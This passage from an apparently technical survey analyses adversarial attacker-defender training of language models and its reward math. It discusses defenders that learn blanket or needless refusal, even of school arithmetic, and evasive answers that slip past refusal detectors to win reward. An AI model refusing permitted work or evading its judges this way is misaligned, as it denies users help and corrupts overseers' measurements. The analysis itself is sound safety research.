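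Some improbable text is readable. *Red-Bandit*'s attack styles include misspellings and uncommon dialects, which people can read fairly easily, but a reference model may assign them low probability. A strong KL penalty would discourage an attacker from using these styles, so the defender could finish training with little practice against prompts that users can easily write.

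## Why defenders fall back on refusal and evasion

As the equilibrium analysis showed, benign prompts discourage blanket refusal only if the defender can distinguish them from harmful ones reliably enough. The sizes of the reward terms determine how reliable that distinction must be.

### How accurate the defender has to be

Let $p$ be the share of benign prompts, $e_h$ the rate at which the defender answers harmful prompts, and $e_b$ the rate at which it refuses benign ones. Assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that an answer is harmful exactly when its prompt is harmful.

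Now compare this defender with one that refuses everything, using Self-RedTeam's reward. Answering a benign prompt instead of refusing it earns $2r_{\text{refusal}}$ more. Answering a harmful prompt instead of refusing it loses $2(r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}})$, because both terms change sign. After cancelling the 2s, discriminating between prompts earns more than refusing everything only if

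$$p\,(1-e_b)\,r_{\text{refusal}} > (1-p)\,e_h\,(r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}).$$

This condition and the limits in the table are calculated from Liu and colleagues' reward, though they don't state the condition themselves. The limits show how many harmful prompts a defender that refuses 10% of benign prompts can answer before it would earn as much by refusing everything.

| Share of benign prompts | Equal reward sizes | MAGIC's sizes (1 and 0.5) | No refusal term |
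|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| 25% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Without a refusal term, the defender earns nothing extra for answering benign prompts, so telling them apart from harmful ones can never earn more than refusing everything. If the refusal and safety terms are equal in size and half the prompts are benign, a defender that tries to tell them apart can be wrong about almost half of the harmful prompts and still earn more than one that refuses everything. This limit on errors falls quickly as benign prompts become rarer. The middle row of the table matches the worst case for drift in Self-RedTeam, where the attacker turns all of its benign seeds into harmful requests.

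The assumption about harmful answers makes these limits strict. If half of the defender's answers to harmful prompts were safe deflections, the 45% limit would rise to 60%.

A model can start training close to the limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 86.4% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and 16.3% of the plain ones in HarmBench. Self-RedTeam's defender receives disguised and plain prompts in equal numbers, so its rate of harmful answers would average roughly 51%. The limit for this model, which rarely refuses benign prompts, is just under 49%. At the start of training, it might therefore have earned slightly more reward by refusing everything.

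### Refusing when in doubt

Training doesn't have to choose between these two strategies for all prompts at once. It can also teach the defender to refuse only the prompts it is unsure about. Let $h$ be the probability that a prompt is harmful, given everything the defender can tell from the text. Under the same assumptions, answering earns more than refusing only if

$$h < \frac{r_{\text{refusal}}}{r_{\text{harm}} + 2r_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

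A defender that maximises its reward refuses a prompt when the probability that the prompt is harmful exceeds a threshold. This threshold is one third when the reward terms are equal in size, and one quarter with MAGIC's sizes. In both cases, the defender will refuse a prompt that has a 60% chance of being benign. Increasing the refusal term raises the threshold, but never above one half.

The attacker's benign rewrites are meant to look suspicious, so more of them exceed the threshold. To answer more of them without losing reward, the defender has to get better at distinguishing them from harmful prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports experiments that similarly suggest a model has to learn how to resolve ambiguity as well as when to refuse.

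### Why refusal is easy to learn

Refusals are also easier to learn than good answers. Their wording is short and predictable, so the KL penalty for learning them is small, as calculated earlier.

Safety-trained models already refuse many harmful requests. *CHASE* trains its defender on about 800 plain harmful requests, which the base model already refuses, and about 800 rewrites that had succeeded as attacks. The model therefore only has to extend its refusals to the rewrites. CHASE leaves benign prompts out of this training and relies on the frozen original weights to preserve helpfulness. In the inequality, $p$ is zero, so the reward gives the defender no reason to answer anything.

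The same refusal also works for every harmful prompt, so each successful refusal reinforces the same few sentences, while a good deflection has to be different for each request. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* reports an extreme case. One generic refusal prefix was enough to earn the reward on every harmful request, and the defence policy learned to refuse even school arithmetic.

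Once a defender refuses almost everything, GRPO has trouble reversing this behavior. If the defender refuses a benign prompt 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain an answer. The other groups contribute nothing to the update. With Self-RedTeam's batch-wide comparison, a refused benign prompt still scores below a refused harmful one. This discourages refusing the benign prompt but doesn't show the model what to write instead.

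A model can also learn to refuse based on superficial features. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) used 289 adversarial samples and 61 benign pieces of technical documentation to test agents trained to resist attacks. The trained agents refused too much of the benign material and still let 62% to 73% of attacks through, while the base models detected 82.7%. The paper attributes the trained agents' errors to keyword-matching shortcuts. These agents did not train against a learning attacker, but their results show that refusing more does not always make a model safer.

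### How far refusal has spread in experiments

The most severe collapse in Liu and colleagues' comparisons came from latent adversarial training (LAT), the method behind LLM-LAT. LAT disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave safely anyway, without an attacker that writes prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 92.4% to 0.4%, or one prompt out of 250. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

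Tests of ordinary instructions can miss needless refusals. The Qwen model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell only from 35.0% to 32.2%, even though it refused almost half of XSTest's safe prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences and found that needless refusals were consistently more common on XSTest than on Open Assistant, a collection of more ordinary requests.

LAT shows how far refusal can spread, but it doesn't use Self-RedTeam's reward. Liu and colleagues' runs without hidden reasoning are more relevant. In those runs, Llama's compliance with WildJailbreak's benign adversarial prompts fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. Compliance was 85.2% with hidden reasoning alone and 93.6% in the full system, which also uses supervised training, so the supervised training accounts for part of the full system's higher compliance.

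The refusals in the run without reasoning reduced the defender's reward surprisingly little. The table estimates each defender's average reward from its results on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. The estimate omits the format term, sets the size of each other reward term to 1, and assumes that half the prompts are benign and that every safe reply to a harmful prompt is a refusal.

| Defender | Harmful answers | Benign prompts refused | Estimated reward |
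|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Llama, original | 67.5% | 1.6% | 0.63 |
| Llama, self-play without reasoning | 2.4% | 47.2% | 1.48 |
| Llama, self-play with reasoning | 14.0% | 14.8% | 1.57 |
| Abliterated Llama, self-play without reasoning | 6.2% | 53.0% | 1.35 |
| Abliterated Llama, self-play with reasoning | 53.6% | 8.2% | 0.85 |

On the safety-trained Llama, the defender without reasoning refuses three times as many benign prompts as the one with reasoning, but its reward is only 0.09 lower. On the abliterated version, the defender that refuses more than half of the benign prompts gets a much higher reward than the one that answers most of them. Its higher reward isn't an error, because it is also far safer, but the reward does little to prevent this much refusal. These rewards are estimated from test prompts and would differ during training.

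Hidden reasoning doesn't always reduce needless refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues' self-play defender complied with 94.0% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts with reasoning and 95.2% without it. Wen and colleagues found a larger drop when they added reasoning to MAGIC's defender on the same Qwen model. It complied with only 70.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 94.5% for their full system. The benefit may be specific to Llama, or to the way Self-RedTeam trains the model to reason.

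An incentive to refuse doesn't always lead to collapse. Wen and colleagues trained one defender only on plain harmful prompts, so it gained nothing by answering, yet it still answered almost all of XSTest's safe prompts. Training may have left its behaviour on those safe prompts unchanged because the reward never covered them.

Self-RedTeam's full system shows no collapse on Qwen, but it may make the models slightly more likely to refuse. Liu and colleagues report that XSTest compliance rose a little at all three model sizes. But La Malfa and colleagues found that it fell at all three, for example from 96.0% to 93.2% at 3B, and Wen and colleagues found that it fell at both sizes they tested. Each fall was only three to nine prompts out of 250, so any one of them could be noise, but compliance fell in all five of these comparisons.

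### Three ways of not complying

Some replies are hard to classify as either refusals or answers. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Instead of openly refusing, the model might say that software problems have many causes and that the manual is a good place to start. This evasive reply contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the user.

A deflection offers the user something useful. In an example from *Refusal Steering* (2025), a user asks for a convincing lie to explain missing work, and the model offers to help with an honest explanation instead. The paper's "deflection with alternative" category requires the model to explicitly reject the original request first. Self-RedTeam's reward also favours this kind of response if the opening sentence leads the judge to label it a refusal.

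Researchers noticed evasion well before they trained attackers and defenders together. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described an earlier assistant that often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. They traced this to human raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Their term "evasive" also covered open refusals, which a refusal term in the reward can penalise. Evasion without an open refusal is harder to penalise because the judge has to recognise it first.

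The next table shows what happens when it doesn't, again with all reward sizes at 1 and the format term left out.

| Defender's answer | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Evasive answer that the judge labels a refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Evasive answer that the judge doesn't label a refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Full answer | −2 | 2 |

An evasive answer that the judge misses earns as much as a full answer on a benign prompt and two points more on a harmful one. So evasion has a higher expected reward than a full answer if there is any chance that the prompt is harmful, and a higher expected reward than refusal if the prompt is more likely to be benign than harmful. If the judge missed every evasive answer, the defender's best strategy would be to evade the prompts that are probably benign and refuse the rest. Even if the defender were certain that a prompt was benign,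 a full answer would earn no more than evasion.

A judge that catches some evasive answers reduces this incentive. If it labels a fraction $c$ of them as refusals, evasion earns more than a full answer only when

$$h > \frac{c}{1+2c}.$$

If the judge catches half of the evasive answers, the defender earns more reward by evading than by answering once the chance of harm exceeds one quarter. If the judge catches all of them, the threshold rises to one third, the same point at which refusing becomes better than answering. Better detection therefore removes the extra incentive to evade but not the incentive to refuse when in doubt.

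### What refusal detectors miss

The simplest refusal detectors search for stock phrases, such as an apology followed by "I can't help". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared this method with human labels on responses to 50 harmful instructions. The phrase search caught only 36% of the refusals, though it mislabeled none of the other responses. A Llama Guard model caught 84% of the refusals and correctly classified 88% of the other responses.

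Phrase searches can also mistake helpful answers for refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three people labelled 200 responses. A phrase-based detector agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time, but found more refusals overall. A reward that used such a detector could penalise the defender for a helpful answer that contained a phrase from the list.

A language model can judge the meaning of a whole answer, but it still needs suitable examples of evasion. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of the refusals it studied were explicit and only 10% implicit, and that no model softened its refusals with hedges. A detector that caught every explicit refusal but no implicit ones would catch 90% of refusals in such a sample. During training, however, the defender could earn more reward by refusing implicitly, and the detector's accuracy would fall.

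Evasive answers are hard to classify even when people give them. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise when politicians avoid a question. In 12 cases it labelled a clear failure to reply as ambivalent. The paper suggests that some of these replies sounded substantive enough to mislead the classifier, while others were too short to give it much evidence. An evasive defender could produce either kind of reply.

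Some studies measure more than open refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* uses GPT-4o-mini to count full and partial refusals of safe prompts separately, and includes both in its rate of needless refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) has a category for replies that give some context but withhold a useful answer. It also checks separately for selective omissions, since an answer can leave out important information without refusing. Neither study tests defenders trained against a learning attacker.

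The compliance figures for Self-RedTeam can't fill this gap, because they count an evasive answer as compliance unless a classifier flags it as a refusal. Liu and colleagues also cut each answer off at 512 tokens before classifying it. The quality of ordinary answers, measured by AlpacaEval 2 win rates, fell after training on the game reward alone. That could be a sign of evasion, but the hidden reasoning format may account for most of the drop, as noted earlier.

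## Keeping the defender helpful, and what it costs

A larger refusal term makes the defender answer more doubtful prompts, but it doesn't improve those answers. Developers have tried several other ways to keep the defender useful. Some reward it for good answers to harmless requests, and others protect answers the model could already write. Most measured gains in helpfulness came with some loss of safety.

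### Disguised benign seeds

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC use disguised benign seeds so that the defender doesn't learn to treat disguise itself as a sign of harm. Wen and colleagues trained MAGIC's attacker to write them before the game started. Its training data combined 20,000 benign prompts, which another model had rewritten to look deceptive, with 8,800 disguised harmful prompts.

Their ablation on Qwen2.5-7B gives some idea of the effect. All figures are percentages.

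| Training | WildJailbreak, ASR | WildJailbreak, benign compliance | XSTest, benign compliance | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| Full MAGIC, defender writes reasoning | 13.6 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 30.8 |

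The defenders in the second and third rows have the same ASR, but the one trained on disguised benign prompts answers far more of them. The other defender trained without any benign prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disguising them. The defender trained against a frozen attacker also had a lower XSTest score and a much lower win rate. Training the attacker as well restored both, but raised the ASR by seven points.

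Self-RedTeam's ablations don't isolate the effect of the benign rewrites either. For all five starting models, the defender trained on a fixed set of prompts complied with more of WildJailbreak's benign prompts than the self-play defender. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rates were 95.2% and 85.2%. The self-play defenders were also safer, so training on more disguised attacks may have made them refuse more often, and the benign rewrites may have offset only part of that. A run in which the attacker disguised only harmful seeds would show how much the benign rewrites contribute.

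*Learning to Attack and Defend* resembles that run because its attacker rewrites only harmful requests and its defender receives benign ones in plain form. Training Qwen2.5-7B against a 7B attacker left XSTest compliance at 95.6% and lowered WildJailbreak compliance from 99.2% to 95.6%. A 14B attacker produced a safer defender, but compliance fell to 93.6% on XSTest and 88.8% on WildJailbreak. The larger losses were on WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts, a type the defender had never seen in training. This is consistent with the argument for including such prompts in training, though the system differs from Self-RedTeam and MAGIC in many other ways.

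### A graded score for helpfulness

A label that only separates refusals from other answers gives the same reward to a thorough answer and a vague one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a graded score for benign requests instead. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the request ($a$) and how detailed it is ($d$), and the reward is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{a\,d}{100}.$$

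Suppose the defender writes four answers to one benign prompt. The ratings below are invented, and the last two columns show the scores GRPO would use for the update.

| Answer | $a$ | $d$ | $\mathcal{H}$ | Update score from $\mathcal{H}$ | Update score from a refusal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 8 | 0.72 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Correct but brief | 9 | 4 | 0.36 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Evasive | 4 | 2 | 0.08 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
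| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

With the refusal label, the update reinforces the evasive answer as strongly as the full one. The graded score discourages evasion but also rewards length, because the brief answer gets half the score of the full one even if the user needed only one sentence.

The defender could also evade the judge by switching languages. The method therefore sets the reward to zero when more than 30% of the letters in a reply to an English request are non-Latin.

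On harmful requests, the defender earns 1 minus the attack score described earlier. The method treats safety and helpfulness as separate reward channels. It normalises and weights them in the same way as the attacker's scores, then normalises the sum across the batch:

$$\hat{A} = \text{normalise}_{\text{batch}}\Big(\sum_c w_c z_c\Big).$$

Here $z_c$ is the answer's normalised score in channel $c$, and $w_c$ is the channel's weight. Normalising is meant to stop a channel whose scores vary widely from dominating the others.

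For the defender, however, each request belongs to only one channel, so the sum has a single term. The calculation is then ordinary GRPO with an extra rescaling across the batch. Separate normalisation matters more for the attacker, because each of its prompts has at least two scores.

This may explain the ablation results. Replacing separate normalisation with a weighted sum made the defender less safe on average, perhaps because it had trained against a worse attacker. XSTest compliance hardly changed, at 95.6% with separate normalisation and 96.8% without it, and the three runs of each version varied by about two points. None of the runs left out the helpfulness score, so its contribution is unknown.

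Normalising within groups can also magnify trivial differences. If four good answers score 0.70, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.74, the best one gets an update score of +1.4. A safe answer gets +1.0 in a group where two answers earn 1 for safety and two earn 0. The defender may therefore learn as much from small differences in how the judge scores good answers as from the difference between safe and harmful ones.

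The helpfulness score stayed high throughout training, and both defenders stayed within one point of the original model on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge. On IFBench, the defender trained against the 7B attacker fell from 31.3% to 29.7%, while the other stayed at 31.3%. These results are encouraging, but they don't include a test like AlpacaEval 2, which would make a decline in ordinary answers easier to see. The graded reward may also not be the only reason performance held up, since the defender is a LoRA adapter on frozen weights and has less room to change than a fully trained model.

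### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Liu and colleagues protect helpfulness by training on examples alongside the game. The extra loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the answer to imitate. Each update uses the gradients of this loss and of the game's loss together.

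The answers come from the model before training. It first answers a benign prompt in its ordinary format. In a new session, it sees the prompt and the answer and writes reasoning that could have led from one to the other. The training example combines the prompt, the reasoning and the answer to show the defender how to use the new reasoning format and still write the kind of answer it wrote before.

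The set has 30,000 prompts. Half are plain benign prompts from WildJailbreak, and half come from HelpSteer3, a collection of general requests. Classifiers removed examples with harmful content or wrongful refusals, which made up less than 3% of the total.

On Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 20.99% to 38.09%, slightly above the original model's 36.91%. But the attack success rate also rose, from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts and from 4.0% to 10.6% on DAN. The fine-tuning examples contain only benign prompts with compliant answers, so some loss of caution is unsurprising.

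The next table gives the WildJailbreak results, in percentages, for all five starting models. "Format" means the defender writes hidden reasoning before its answer.

| Starting model | ASR, no format | ASR, format | ASR, format and fine-tuning | Benign compliance, no format | Benign compliance, format | Benign compliance, format and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 89.2 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
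| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 31.8 | 48.9 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.8 | 27.2 | 37.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 52.8 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 6.2 | 53.6 | 24.0 | 47.0 | 91.8 | 80.6 |

Fine-tuning made the defender more compliant and less safe on the four safety-trained models, but less compliant and safer on the abliterated Llama. A diagram of the procedure shows the safety-trained Llama writing the example answers. If the abliterated run used those same examples, fine-tuning may have passed on some of the safety-trained Llama's caution, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

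### Did the game or the format cause the loss?

Fine-tuning looks essential if one compares only the two Qwen2.5-14B runs that use the reasoning format. But, as noted earlier, self-play without the format had a win rate of 37.73% even without fine-tuning. The other starting models show much the same pattern on AlpacaEval 2 (win rates in percentages):

| Starting model | Original | Self-play, no format | Fixed prompts, format | Self-play, format | Self-play, format and fine-tuning |
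|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.1 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4 | 31.7 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.9 | 37.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 19.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 16.3 |

Self-play without the format changed the safety-trained models' win rate by at most two points, while self-play with the format lowered it by 7 to 16 points. Training on fixed prompts, with no attacker, lowered the Qwen models' win rates by about as much. The format therefore seems to have caused most of the loss there, and fine-tuning mainly repaired it. The abliterated Llama, by contrast, lost 5.5 points without the format and only another 3.2 with it.

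The IFEval results were similar. The original Qwen2.5-3B passed 63.4% of prompts, the model trained with self-play without the format passed 62.0%, and the one trained with the format passed 44.1%. Fine-tuning raised that last score to 54.9%, which recovered about half of the loss, although the same model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate recovered completely.

(The description of the ablations in Liu and colleagues is inconsistent. Their list of runs implies that the fine-tuned version has no reasoning format, but their discussion of the results says that it does. The discussion is probably right, since the fine-tuning examples contain reasoning.)

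Dropping the format may be a better choice for Qwen2.5-14B than for Llama. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play without the format had an ASR 6.4 points lower on WildJailbreak than the full system, while its win rate was only 0.4 points lower and its benign compliance about two points lower. On Llama, the defender trained without the format refused almost half of the disguised benign prompts, and the attacks were the least varied of the self-play and attacker-only runs.

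Wen and colleagues also found that the format harmed the defender, so MAGIC requires it only of the attacker. The main harm was the rise in needless refusals described earlier; the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by only 2.4 points. But in Self-RedTeam's runs on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, the format hardly changed XSTest compliance (96.0% with it, 96.9% without).

MAGIC also shows that removing the reasoning format doesn't always protect ordinary answers. Its Qwen2.5-14B defender has no reasoning format and no fine-tuning, yet its win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0% and its XSTest compliance from 93.6% to 88.8%. In the same tests, Self-RedTeam's fine-tuned 14B model had a win rate of 42.5%. So the game reward alone can damage ordinary answers, and fine-tuning may help even when the model has no new format to learn.

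Two further runs would make the causes clearer. One would fine-tune a defender that plays the game without the format. The other would have the original model use the format without any reinforcement learning, to separate the effect of the format from that of the training rewards.

### A limit on harm with an adjustable penalty

The rewards described so far fix the relative value of safety and helpfulness before training begins. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023, adjusts it during training. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm from human judgements, then looks for the most helpful model whose average harm stays below a limit. In simplified form, with $J_{\text{help}}$ and $J_{\text{harm}}$ for the two averages and $\varepsilon$ for the limit, the problem is

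$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_{\text{help}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{harm}}(\pi) - \varepsilon\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts here as the penalty for harm. A simple way to update it, with step size $\eta$, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\text{harm}} - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The penalty rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is within the limit.

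Suppose the defender earns 1 for answering a benign prompt, loses $\lambda$ for answering a harmful one, and earns 0 for any refusal. If a prompt has probability $h$ of being harmful, answering earns more than refusing when

$$h < \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

The defender refuses when the chance of harm exceeds 50% at a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and when it exceeds 10% at $\lambda = 9$. Unlike a fixed penalty, an adaptive $\lambda$ corrects a defender that refuses everything. Such a defender causes no harm, so $\lambda$ keeps falling until answering earns more than refusing for most prompts.

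A learning attacker makes the multiplier harder to use, because the harm rate then depends on the attacker. If the attacker gets worse, the defender will appear to be within the limit, and the penalty will fall even though other attacks might still work. A very strong attacker could raise the penalty until the defender refused almost everything. A second limit, on refusals of benign prompts, would expose that problem, but the defender might be unable to satisfy both limits.

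Safe RLHF-V (2025) applies the same approach to models that also read images. Self-RedTeam uses penalties that Liu and colleagues interpret as constraints, but their size is fixed throughout training. MAGIC, AdvGame and *Learning to Attack and Defend* don't use an adjustable multiplier either, so the results of these four papers can't show how well one would work against an attacker that is also learning.

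### Rewarding safe partial help

Another remedy changes what the defender should do with a harmful request, as AdvGame does by rewarding deflection above refusal.

This changes the best response to an ambiguous prompt. Take the earlier example scores for AdvGame, where a good deflection of a harmful request earns 9, a flat refusal 4 and a harmful answer 1. On a benign request, the compliance judge might give 9 to a full answer, 1 to a deflection and 0 to a refusal. If the prompt has probability $h$ of being harmful, the average scores are

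$$\text{answer: } 9 - 8h, \qquad \text{deflect: } 1 + 8h, \qquad \text{refuse: } 4h.$$

The defender should answer when the prompt is more likely to be benign than harmful, and deflect otherwise. Refusing is never the best choice here. If the defender deflects, a user whose harmless question looked suspicious would at least get some related information.

Paulus and colleagues found that AdvGame's main version kept or improved the quality of ordinary answers on most tests, without supervised fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 29.9% to 32.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 33.6% to 41.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the Arena-Hard score also rose, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 29.9% to 27.6%.

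Deflection may contribute little to the defender's helpfulness. On benign seeds, AdvGame's judge compares two answers for how directly and helpfully they comply, so the defender can keep improving even when neither answer is a refusal. No run rewards refusal instead of deflection, so the effects of the deflection and compliance criteria can't be separated.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, also rewards safe partial help, though it has no attacker that learns alongside the model. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. If both range from 0 to 1, a detailed but dangerous answer might get $0 \times 1 = 0$, and a safe answer that covers part of the request might get $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. A curt refusal is safe but scores low because it hardly helps. OpenAI designed the method mainly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, where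 the model can't decide from the request alone whether to answer.

The main drawback of this approach is that the judge has to recognise when a partial answer reveals too much, which is harder than identifying a plain refusal as safe. Deflecting harmless requests can also inflate measured benign compliance, as evasion does.

### A second model that gives feedback

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, which replaces the attacker with a cooperating model. One model drafts an answer, and the other can suggest a change, for example when the draft is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. The first model then revises its answer.

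The feedback model earns the improvement that its advice produces:

$$R_{\text{feedback}} = R(\text{revised answer}) - R(\text{draft}).$$

If a needless refusal scores 0 and the revised answer scores 1, the feedback model gets a reward of 1. If its advice turns a good answer into a refusal, it gets −1. The feedback model therefore loses reward when its advice makes the defender too cautious, whereas an attacker whose reward is opposed to the defender's gets more reward when the defender refuses needlessly.

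Zhang and colleagues report fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals. Their method requires a second model that stays in use after training, although it can leave a satisfactory draft unchanged. Because the two models cooperate, neither generates new attacks, so they can prepare only for the kinds of prompt in their training data. Paulus and colleagues treat such a collaborative game as a valid alternative to their own, but they don't compare the two in experiments.

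### Comparing compliance across papers

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam's Llama defender complies with 93.6% of WildJailbreak's benign adversarial prompts. Paulus and colleagues report 72.8% for Self-RedTeam on the same base model, but they trained their own copy of the Llama defender with the public code and scored it with GPT-4o instead of a guard classifier.

The Qwen results help separate the two causes because both Paulus and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B checkpoints that Liu and colleagues had released. All figures are percentages.

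| Model | WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam paper | WildJailbreak, MAGIC paper | WildJailbreak, AdvGame paper | XSTest, Self-RedTeam paper | XSTest, MAGIC paper | XSTest, AdvGame paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 99.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
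| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 93.6 | Copied | 72.8 | 94.9 | Copied | 75.6 |

On WildJailbreak, the three papers' scores differ by at most one point wherever they test the same model, so the 20.8-point gap on Llama probably comes mostly from the checkpoint rather than the judge. The two judges could still score this defender differently, for instance if it often gave evasive answers. Scoring both Llama checkpoints with both judges would settle the question.

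The other results also suggest that the copy is a different kind of defender from Liu and colleagues' version. Its ASR on WildJailbreak is 11.5%, compared with 21.4% for theirs, so it is safer as well as less compliant. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate is 13.1%, less than half of the original Llama's in the same tests. Liu and colleagues' Llama run without fine-tuning also had a lower ASR, compliance and win rate than their full system. Little or no fine-tuning could explain the copy's results, but so could other differences in training.

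After training, AdvGame's Llama defender complied with 69.9% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, down from 98.8%. Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 100.0% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues summarise AdvGame's results as a slight decrease in compliance, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. On XSTest, however, the Llama defender's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, and its answers to ordinary prompts improved. It seems to have become better at answering plain questions but much more likely to refuse harmless ones that look like attacks.

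By contrast, MAGIC's Llama defender complied with 96.8% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts in Wen and colleagues' tests. The compliance gap between MAGIC and AdvGame is probably real, because the judges gave very similar results for the original Llama on this benchmark. But AdvGame was also safer on WildJailbreak, with an ASR of 6.4% compared with MAGIC's 14.7%, although ASRs are harder to compare between the papers than compliance rates.

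XSTest figures from different papers are much less comparable. Scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B differ by more than 12 points, and the papers disagree about whether Self-RedTeam raises or lowers compliance.

This undermines one comparison in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which reports higher XSTest compliance for its defenders (95.6% and 93.6%) than for Self-RedTeam (82.8%) or AdvGame (81.2%). The two lower figures come from the AdvGame paper, where the original Qwen model scores only 82.4%, while the same model scores 95.6% in the new paper's test. Compared with the original model in each test, Self-RedTeam gained 0.4 points, AdvGame lost 1.2, one new defender was unchanged, and the other lost 2.0. The apparent advantage of more than ten points therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between the tests.

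## When the attacker stops learning

A defender learns to resist attacks by training against ones that still work. The attacker may stop finding new ones if all its attacks fail and earn the same reward, or if one works so reliably that the attacker gains nothing by trying others.

### When every attack fails

A GRPO group in which every output earns the same reward contributes nothing to the update, so with yes-or-no rewards the attacker learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If each attack succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

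$$1 - (1-q)^8 - q^8.$$

| Success rate | Groups with mixed outcomes | Groups needed for one mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 34% | 3 |
| 1% | 8% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |

A rare success still has a strong effect. When one attack in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an update score of +2.6, and each of the seven failures gets −0.4. But the attacker seldom has a success to learn from. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 would contain at least one success 47% of the time, though it would need eight times as many attacks, answers and verdicts for each seed.

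The table can also overstate the share of mixed groups, because its figures are calculated as if every seed were equally hard. If one seed in five always worked and the other four never did, the success rate would be 20%, but no group would be mixed.

When the rewards tie, the KL penalty still pulls the attacker towards the reference model. In MAGIC, the penalty is a separate term in the loss. Self-RedTeam subtracts it from the reward before normalising across the batch. A complete tie is less likely there, since a failed attack on one seed can still score below a success on another. But if every attack in the batch earned the same reward, only differences in the penalty would remain, and dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge them to the size of an ordinary update. A small $\beta$ wouldn't prevent this, because the division cancels it out. A long run of failures could therefore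 undo some of what the attacker had learned.

### What is left to optimise

When all attacks fail, minor parts of the reward determine the update. MAGIC, for example, gives its attacker a bonus for following the required format. If seven of eight failed attacks follow the format, each of the seven gets a normalized advantage of +0.4 and the other gets −2.6, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01. Once every attack follows the format, this difference disappears too.

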